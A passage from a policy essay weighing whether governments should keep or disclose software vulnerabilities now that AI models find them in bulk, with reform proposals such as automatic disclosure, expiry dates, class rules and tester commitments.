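The idea that any agency is behaving this way is a guess based on incentives. Ablon was already advising people on the offensive side in 2017 to hold a few flaws for each software package and to rely on any one of them only for short-term operations, but no public evidence shows that the NSA or GCHQ has enlarged its stock. The size of the inflow from government testing and the capacity of the board are also guesses, so the queue in this example may not exist. There is much firmer evidence that models find real flaws in bulk and that maintainers can't keep up with the reports. The evidence that different people's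 models find the same flaws comes from several independent projects and is hard to dismiss, although nobody has calculated a rate from it.

There is also evidence against the most alarming premise, that criminals will quickly exploit whatever AI finds. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. That is 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* adds that more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's project had led to only 126 published CVE entries at the time, so the public sample was small. The 1.3 percent also may not show that rediscovery of a flaw the government has kept would do little damage. The 1,061 flaws were public, so vendors could patch them and defenders could watch for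 attacks. Nobody can do either for a flaw the government has kept, so the harm from its rediscovery could be a good deal worse.

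## Proposals for changing the processes, and the arguments for and against

Officials and their critics agree that governments should disclose most of the flaws they find, but they disagree about the rest and about what should happen to a flaw before anyone decides whether to disclose it.

### The case for keeping some flaws

Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, summarized the argument in an interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, soon after the White House published the 2017 charter. Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the charter, added a promise about review. Their combined argument has four premises.

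1. Governments sometimes need to get into the network of a terrorist group, a serious crime group or a country trying to build nuclear weapons. Hannigan pointed out that "you can't ring them up and ask for their login details".
2. Getting in takes flaws that the target has not patched. An agency that withheld nothing would have "basically no tools to do the job".
3. Officials can pick out the flaws that nobody less sophisticated than the main Western governments is likely to find, and whose secrecy does not endanger the wider public. Hannigan put these at under 10 percent.
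4. Officials give a flaw up when circumstances change. Joyce said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* that retention was "not a lifetime waiver" and that the board looked at each flaw again every six months.

Ian Levy of the NCSC drew the same conclusion in 2018, when he told Infosecurity Magazine that disclosing everything would be "naïve".

Few critics dispute that agencies need to get into some networks. The claim that they need undisclosed flaws to do so is too strong, because many organisations take months to install patches and an agency can attack them with known flaws. But a well-run ministry or weapons programme patches quickly, so an agency that disclosed every flaw it found would probably lose access to its hardest targets.

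The third premise has weakened the most over time. When a model that anyone can download finds the missing check in the web server, the flaw fails Hannigan's test. If only an unreleased model can find it, the flaw may pass until the developer releases the model.

Hannigan and Joyce both said that their governments disclosed about 90 percent or more of the flaws they found. That percentage is reassuring only if the total is small. An agency that finds 40 flaws and withholds 10 percent of them keeps four secret. If AI raises the total to 1,000, the agency keeps 100 secret while still disclosing 90 percent.

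Joyce's promise is hard to check. The charter requires a review every year, not every six months. Joyce also said that officials would very probably disclose a flaw once they understood that others knew of it and were using it. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA* describes a possible counterexample. A leak exposed the zero-days of Hacking Team, which sold spying software to governments. Schneier thought the NSA had probably broken into the company years earlier. If so, it could have had those flaws patched and chose not to. The break-in is Schneier's assumption, so the case casts doubt on Joyce's claim but doesn't disprove it.

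### The case for disclosing nearly all

Microsoft made the best-known version of the opposite case after WannaCry, and civil-liberties groups have supplied parts of it.

1. Everybody runs the same products. The government can't keep a hole open in a foreign ministry's web server without keeping it open in hospitals at home.
2. Secrets get out, because someone else finds the flaw or steals the exploit. Michelle Richardson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told FCW that whether agencies hold "two exploits or two thousand", they have to explain how they will keep them safe.
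3. The people who would suffer have no vote. When EternalBlue escaped, Microsoft had to repair the damage and NHS patients lost appointments.
4. Disclosure leads to a patch, and enough people install it to matter.

Microsoft concluded that governments should report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them, and it called for an international agreement to that effect, a Digital Geneva Convention. Civil-liberties groups mostly made smaller demands, such as more openness and rules set by Congress. The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016) reported that consumer advocates were asking how the government regulated its own hacking. Earlier that year, the FBI had ended its public fight with Apple by buying a flaw. The former officials suggested that the White House was losing public trust by refusing to explain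 how it weighed intelligence against security.

The fourth premise is the weakest. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and maintainers have so far fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them.

Defenders of retention also object that rival states will keep the flaws they find secret whatever Washington does. That is true, but a patch also stops any rival that has found the same flaw from using it. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article that describes AI-enabled discovery emerging in both the United States and China. If the two countries' models tend to find the same flaws, disclosure prevents both countries from exploiting them. But if the models tend to find different flaws, an American agency that discloses one loses the use of it without closing any that China was using. Nobody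 seems to have measured how often the models find the same flaws.

The dispute depends largely on how soon others find a flaw and how many users a patch reaches. Neither side could have known these well in 2017, and AI is changing both.

### Moving beyond the VEP

In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued for moving beyond the US vulnerabilities equities process (VEP). Healey had called it "a good process for a critical function" in 2016, and Daniel ran it under Obama. They expect AI to find a flood of flaws and argue that this demands changes to how the government retains flaws for offensive operations. They also recall that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendors, so an argument for reform need not assume that the agency always prefers secrecy.

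A sceptic can answer that companies report most of these flaws straight to maintainers, so they never reach the board. But intelligence agencies have the new models too. The Financial Times reported, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI*, that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to support its use of Mythos, possibly for offensive operations against countries such as China and Iran. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, warned in April of a coming argument over whether to disclose or retain the flaws the model finds, according to *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), an unsigned news digest. Even if submissions stayed at a few dozen a year, faster rediscovery would make retaining each flaw riskier than it was in 2017.

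Some of the choices have also moved out of government. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, the former officials Ben Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, and Michael Sulmeyer discussed Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private equities process. Anthropic chose which organisations got Mythos Preview early and could therefore look for holes in their products first. The Equities Review Board had no formal part in that choice because it considers only what agencies submit to it.

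The White House has not published a replacement for the charter. Narrower changes could still fix particular weaknesses, and governments or companies have already partly tried some of them.

### Disclosure unless somebody objects in time

The charter presumes disclosure, but a vendor hears nothing until an official acts. Under an automatic rule, disclosure would go ahead unless an agency won an exception. For example, if Commerce submitted the missing-check vulnerability and no agency had won an exception by the tenth business day, Commerce would send the volunteers the details whether or not the board had met. The government would publish the total number of exceptions.

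This would help most when many flaws are waiting to be assessed. At present, a flaw that nobody has had time to assess stays secret even though nobody has decided that it should. Google's Project Zero has the same difficulty as a finder of flaws. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that the parts of its policy that depend on negotiating with vendors are "quickly becoming unmanageable".

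Disclosure is irreversible, so if a missed deadline triggers it, an overworked CIA analyst could lose access that was protecting people's lives. The rule could allow one short hold on request, perhaps ten days, with no reasons required. Agencies might then request a hold on every vulnerability, so the government would also need to count the holds.

A limit on the number of retained flaws doesn't account for how quickly others rediscover them, so a stock of twenty can become far more dangerous without exceeding the limit. A better limit would apply to the sum of the flaws' yearly rediscovery rates. A limit of 1.2 would allow twenty flaws at RAND's 2017 rate (20 × 0.059). It would allow only one if flaws now last a year on average before someone else finds them.

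Agencies would have a motive to underestimate how often outsiders find retained flaws, but reviewers could check the estimates afterwards. If the estimates for a year added up to 1.2 discoveries and outsiders found six of the flaws, officials could hardly blame bad luck. If the estimates were right and the discoveries independent, outsiders would find six or more in fewer than two years in a thousand.

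No government appears to have adopted automatic disclosure. The American process exempts flaws that the finder plans to disclose quickly, which has a similar result, but only when the finder wants to disclose. The United States has published one count of disclosed flaws and none of retained ones. Officials might object that publishing the number of retained flaws would help adversaries, though adversaries still would not know which products to worry about.

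### Rules for whole classes of flaw

The board could also save time by setting rules for types of flaws. One rule might require agencies to disclose any flaw that lets a stranger take over widely used server software. Another might let them keep a flaw secret for up to a year if it affects only equipment made for a hostile army. Staff would apply the rules to each new flaw and send the board only those that no rule covers. The missing check falls under the first rule, so the volunteers could hear about it within days.

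Handling vulnerabilities by class can miss a flaw that should be treated differently from the rest. For example, a controller that officials know only from foreign military bases might also run the pumps at an American waterworks. Britain's rule excluding products that vendors no longer support has the same weakness, as BlueKeep showed in 2019, when Microsoft patched versions of Windows it had stopped supporting.

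Whoever does the sorting would also have a lot of power. An agency could file the missing check under "software used by a foreign ministry", which would be accurate but badly misleading. Any board member should therefore be able to pull a flaw out for separate review, and an inspector general with the right clearances could check a sample. If staff had put 30 of 300 flaws under the wrong rule, a random check of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes.

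I would trust class rules for disclosure more than for retention. An agency that loses access because officials wrongly disclosed a flaw will complain, but the people put at risk when officials wrongly retain one don't know about it and so can't object.

Both governments already exclude some classes of flaws from review, such as misconfigurations in the United States. Neither has published rules for deciding by class whether to disclose or retain a flaw.

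### Expiry dates on retention

The United States and Britain both require a retained flaw to be reviewed again within a year. If the review is delayed, the flaw stays secret. An expiry date would require the government to tell the vendor on that day unless the board had voted again to keep the flaw secret.

Professional vulnerability researchers have been shortening their disclosure deadlines. Since 2021, Project Zero has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and up to 30 more for users to install the patch. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws, and to 45 for the rest.

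These deadlines apply to vendors and start when the vendor learns of the flaw. They matter to intelligence agencies because they rest partly on a judgement about how soon somebody else will find the same flaw. Silvanovich writes that a flaw reported today poses a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported last year. An agency that keeps a critical flaw for a year before reviewing it again is relying on secrecy for about twelve times as long as Anthropic now allows a vendor.

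The board could base the date on the risk of rediscovery it will accept. A 10 percent limit would allow nearly two years at RAND's old rate, but only five or six weeks if flaws last a year on average before rediscovery. For a flaw found with an unreleased model, the board could also end retention when the developer releases the model, if that comes first.

An intelligence officer would object that operations do not end on schedule. Disclosure can also expose an operation after it ends, because a ministry that reads about the flaw may search its records for signs of past use. Silvanovich also thinks it is reasonable to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as the patch appears, so each expiry would endanger users who are slow to patch.

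The board could renew its decision to retain a vulnerability needed for a live operation, perhaps requiring more votes each time. The danger to users who are slow to patch is a weaker objection, since it arises no matter when the government discloses. Waiting reduces that danger only if people are already giving up the product.

Neither government has published an automatic expiry rule. Both have a periodic review instead, which is weaker. Joyce's six-month figure suggests that the American board may once have worked faster than its charter requires.

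### A statute in place of a charter

On the day the charter came out, New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) welcomed the transparency but warned that any administration could undo the process "with the stroke of a pen". Andi Wilson, the think tank's policy analyst, wanted Congress to pass the Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking (PATCH) Act, which senators of both parties had introduced that May, days after WannaCry. The bill would have established an equities board by law and made the Secretary of Homeland Security its chair, so that a department with a mainly defensive job led it.

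Joyce thought the charter had made legislation unnecessary. FCW found that the charter included many of the bill's provisions, and Joyce said it covered "the gaps and holes" that the senators had in mind. The charter did not address Wilson's main complaint, because a later president can rewrite the charter.

A better objection is that a statute is slow to change. If Congress had required a yearly review in 2017, agencies might now cite the law as permission to wait a year. Congress could avoid this by writing into law the presumption of disclosure, the board's membership and a duty on testing bodies to submit or disclose vulnerabilities, while letting the board set deadlines. Congress could also write a worse rule than the present one if a majority wanted the government to do more hacking.

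In 2019 Congress passed a reporting law that adopted a small part of what the reformers had proposed. The public has so far seen one incomplete appendix, which suggests that a statute needs some means of enforcement.

The PATCH Act never became law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a successor. Hannigan told The Cipher Brief in 2017 that the British process was not in legislation either. Since then Britain has put the judicial commissioner's oversight into regulations, but the presumption of disclosure is still GCHQ's own policy.

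### A secretariat outside the NSA

The NSA looks for flaws and uses them against foreign networks. It also defends the most sensitive American systems, keeps the board's records as its secretariat, and is responsible for flaws in the cryptography it has approved. Since June 2026 it has helped run the classified testing of AI models, and its director decides which models count as covered. Steptoe's law firm briefing, *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, lists the director as a member of the clearinghouse for companies' reports, though the order gives the agency only a consulting role.

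The secretariat has no extra vote, but it can influence a decision through how it describes a flaw to other agencies. Fewer agencies will respond to a notice of "a memory error in a server program" than to a notice of a way to take over several million websites. The secretariat also drafts the annual report from which Congress learns how the process is working. If the agency that runs the secretariat also tested the model, found the flaw and wants to use it, it may write the summary before anyone outside the agency sees the file.

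In 2016 Schwartz and Knake recommended moving the job of administering the equities process to the Department of Homeland Security, where it would now probably fall to CISA. The most serious objection is CISA's current condition. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Trump administration has cut the agency's staff by a third, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild the agency's relationships with industry. Both would have to happen before the move.

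Security is also a concern. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist, warned in the same article that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries". She was referring to Gold Eagle, but a second store of zero-days would attract the same adversaries. The NSA can fairly say that it has more experience of guarding secrets than a civilian agency, although the tools that the Shadow Brokers published were almost certainly the NSA's.

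A smaller change might achieve most of the benefit. The NSA could keep storing the records while the National Cyber Director's office, in the White House, wrote the notices and the annual report from the original submissions. That would require a few staff with security clearances but no second vault.

The US government has been moving the other way, toward a bigger role for intelligence agencies in assessing AI models. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) described the administration in May as debating this change, and the June order gave the NSA a role. Britain has a different compromise, in which the head of the NCSC, the defensive cybersecurity agency, normally decides whether to disclose a vulnerability, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

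### A promise by the testers

CAISI or AISI could publicly commit to reporting every flaw its tests find in somebody else's product. The commitment would need two deadlines. The first would limit the time between a tester confirming the exploit and the vendor hearing about it, perhaps to seven business days to match the charter's target. The second would limit the time between that report and the publication of details, a period that Anthropic and Project Zero are shortening. With only the second deadline, a testing body could hold a flaw for a year and then give the volunteers who maintain the software 30 days to fix it.

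Before anyone knows how useful a flaw is, the public commitment would establish that the testers intend to disclose it. The American exemption for rapid disclosure depends on that intention, which the CIA could now change by asking Commerce to wait. With the commitment in place, the CIA would have to ask Commerce to break it. In Britain, the commitment would require AISI to tell the volunteers, which no published rule clearly does.

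Supporters also expect companies to share more with testers who make such a promise, but the evidence for this is thin. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, predicts that companies will hesitate over liability, antitrust law and reputation. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's alert, raises concerns about liability and confidentiality. A promise to disclose would not resolve the liability or antitrust concerns. If the report of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA is right, at least one leading developer is willing to help with work that may include attacks.

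Developers also benefit from testing regardless of the rules on flaws in other people's software, as OpenAI did when CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The rules would probably have only a modest effect on developers, mostly on their reputations, since a developer could be embarrassed by reports that a government had used a model the developer had lent it to stockpile exploits.

Commercial vendors have more reason to care than the volunteers who maintain the web server, who have little to withhold because anyone can download their code. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that coordinating vulnerabilities "succeeds or fails on trust". A company that sells closed software could refuse to give testers its source code or discuss its unpatched flaws with them. Without a promise, governments would probably lose most cooperation from commercial vendors, whose products outsiders find hardest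 to examine. This is a guess based on incentives, and nobody has published a comparison.

An intelligence agency would lose little in new flaws, since it can run a capable model on the web server itself. It would lose more when testers found and reported a flaw that it already held and was using. If the agency held 20 flaws and testers had a 5 percent chance of finding each one in a year, it would lose about one a year to the testing. Testers could avoid this by asking the NSA about each flaw before reporting it, but the NSA would then learn of every flaw in time to object, which would make the promise much weaker.

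The better reply to the concern about agencies losing access is that if a testing body's model can find a flaw, other people's models will soon be able to find it too. The agency's secret would not have lasted anyway. This argument is weaker for flaws found with an unreleased model, because the agency might otherwise have kept its access for several more months.

A promise from the NSA would be harder to believe, because its tests are classified. The NSA could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding on the day of discovery, as Anthropic does, and reveal the finding after the flaw is patched. Anyone could then see how long the NSA had waited, though not whether it had left any findings out.

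The order in which people hear about a flaw also matters. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes a five-stage plan from OpenAI, drawn from its work with the PHP project, in which maintainers decide who learns first. A testing body that followed the plan would tell the volunteer maintainers before any other agency and let them choose whom to warn next.

Anthropic and Project Zero have adopted public deadlines for disclosing vulnerabilities, and DARPA planned to report every unplanted flaw that systems in its contest found. CAISI, AISI and the NSA have not published a comparable commitment.
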